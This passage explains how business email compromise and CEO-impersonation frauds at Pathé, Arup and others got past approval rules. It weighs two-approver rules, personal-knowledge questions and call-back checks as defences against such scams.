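Pathé lost money even though two executives knew about the payments. The director of its Dutch branch and the branch's chief financial officer both thought the request strange, but they sent over €800,000, and more later, according to Malwarebytes' *Business email compromise scam costs Pathé $21.5 million*. The email had told them that the purchase of a company in Dubai "must remain strictly confidential". Two approvers are not much better than one if both have read the same false email and believe they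 mustn't ask anyone else. The second may also assume that the first has checked. A two-approver rule works best when the second person has to confirm independently that the deal exists.

Ferrari's executive asked a question that only the real chief executive could answer. A similar test happened by accident in the French mask fraud, when the false minister addressed Macky Sall, then president of Senegal, with the formal *vous*, although Sall and the real minister knew each other well enough to use *tu*, according to IOL. Better AI wouldn't necessarily have prevented either slip, because neither depended on how good the imitation looked or sounded. But this check requires a personal relationship. A payments clerk who has never spoken with the chief executive has no private knowledge to test, and an impostor who has read the executive's email may know the answer.

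A call-back check doesn't have that limitation. It would almost certainly have exposed the fraud against the American company in 2015, since the accountant discovered the theft as soon as she spoke to her real chief executive. At Arup, contact with head office also revealed the fraud, but only after the money had gone. None of these cases clearly shows a routine call-back stopping a payment in time, probably because such successes leave no loss to report and so rarely make the news.

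Calling to check is worthless if the impostor supplied the number, and it can also fail if the real executive is hard to reach. The American company's website listed the events its chief executive would attend that year, so a fraudster could choose a day when he was away. Less often, a criminal may have taken over the executive's phone number by persuading the mobile operator to move it to another device.

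The harder problem is getting employees to make the call. Europol, the European Union's police agency, lists warning signs of CEO fraud that include a demand for absolute confidentiality and direct contact from a senior official who doesn't normally get in touch. An employee may feel that checking such a request would insult the boss or endanger the deal. Companies can make checking easier by requiring the call for every payment to a new account, whoever asks for it, and by having the bank or the payment system block the transfer until a second employee has recorded the result. If the chief executive can waive the rule, an impersonator could get around it by posing as the chief executive.
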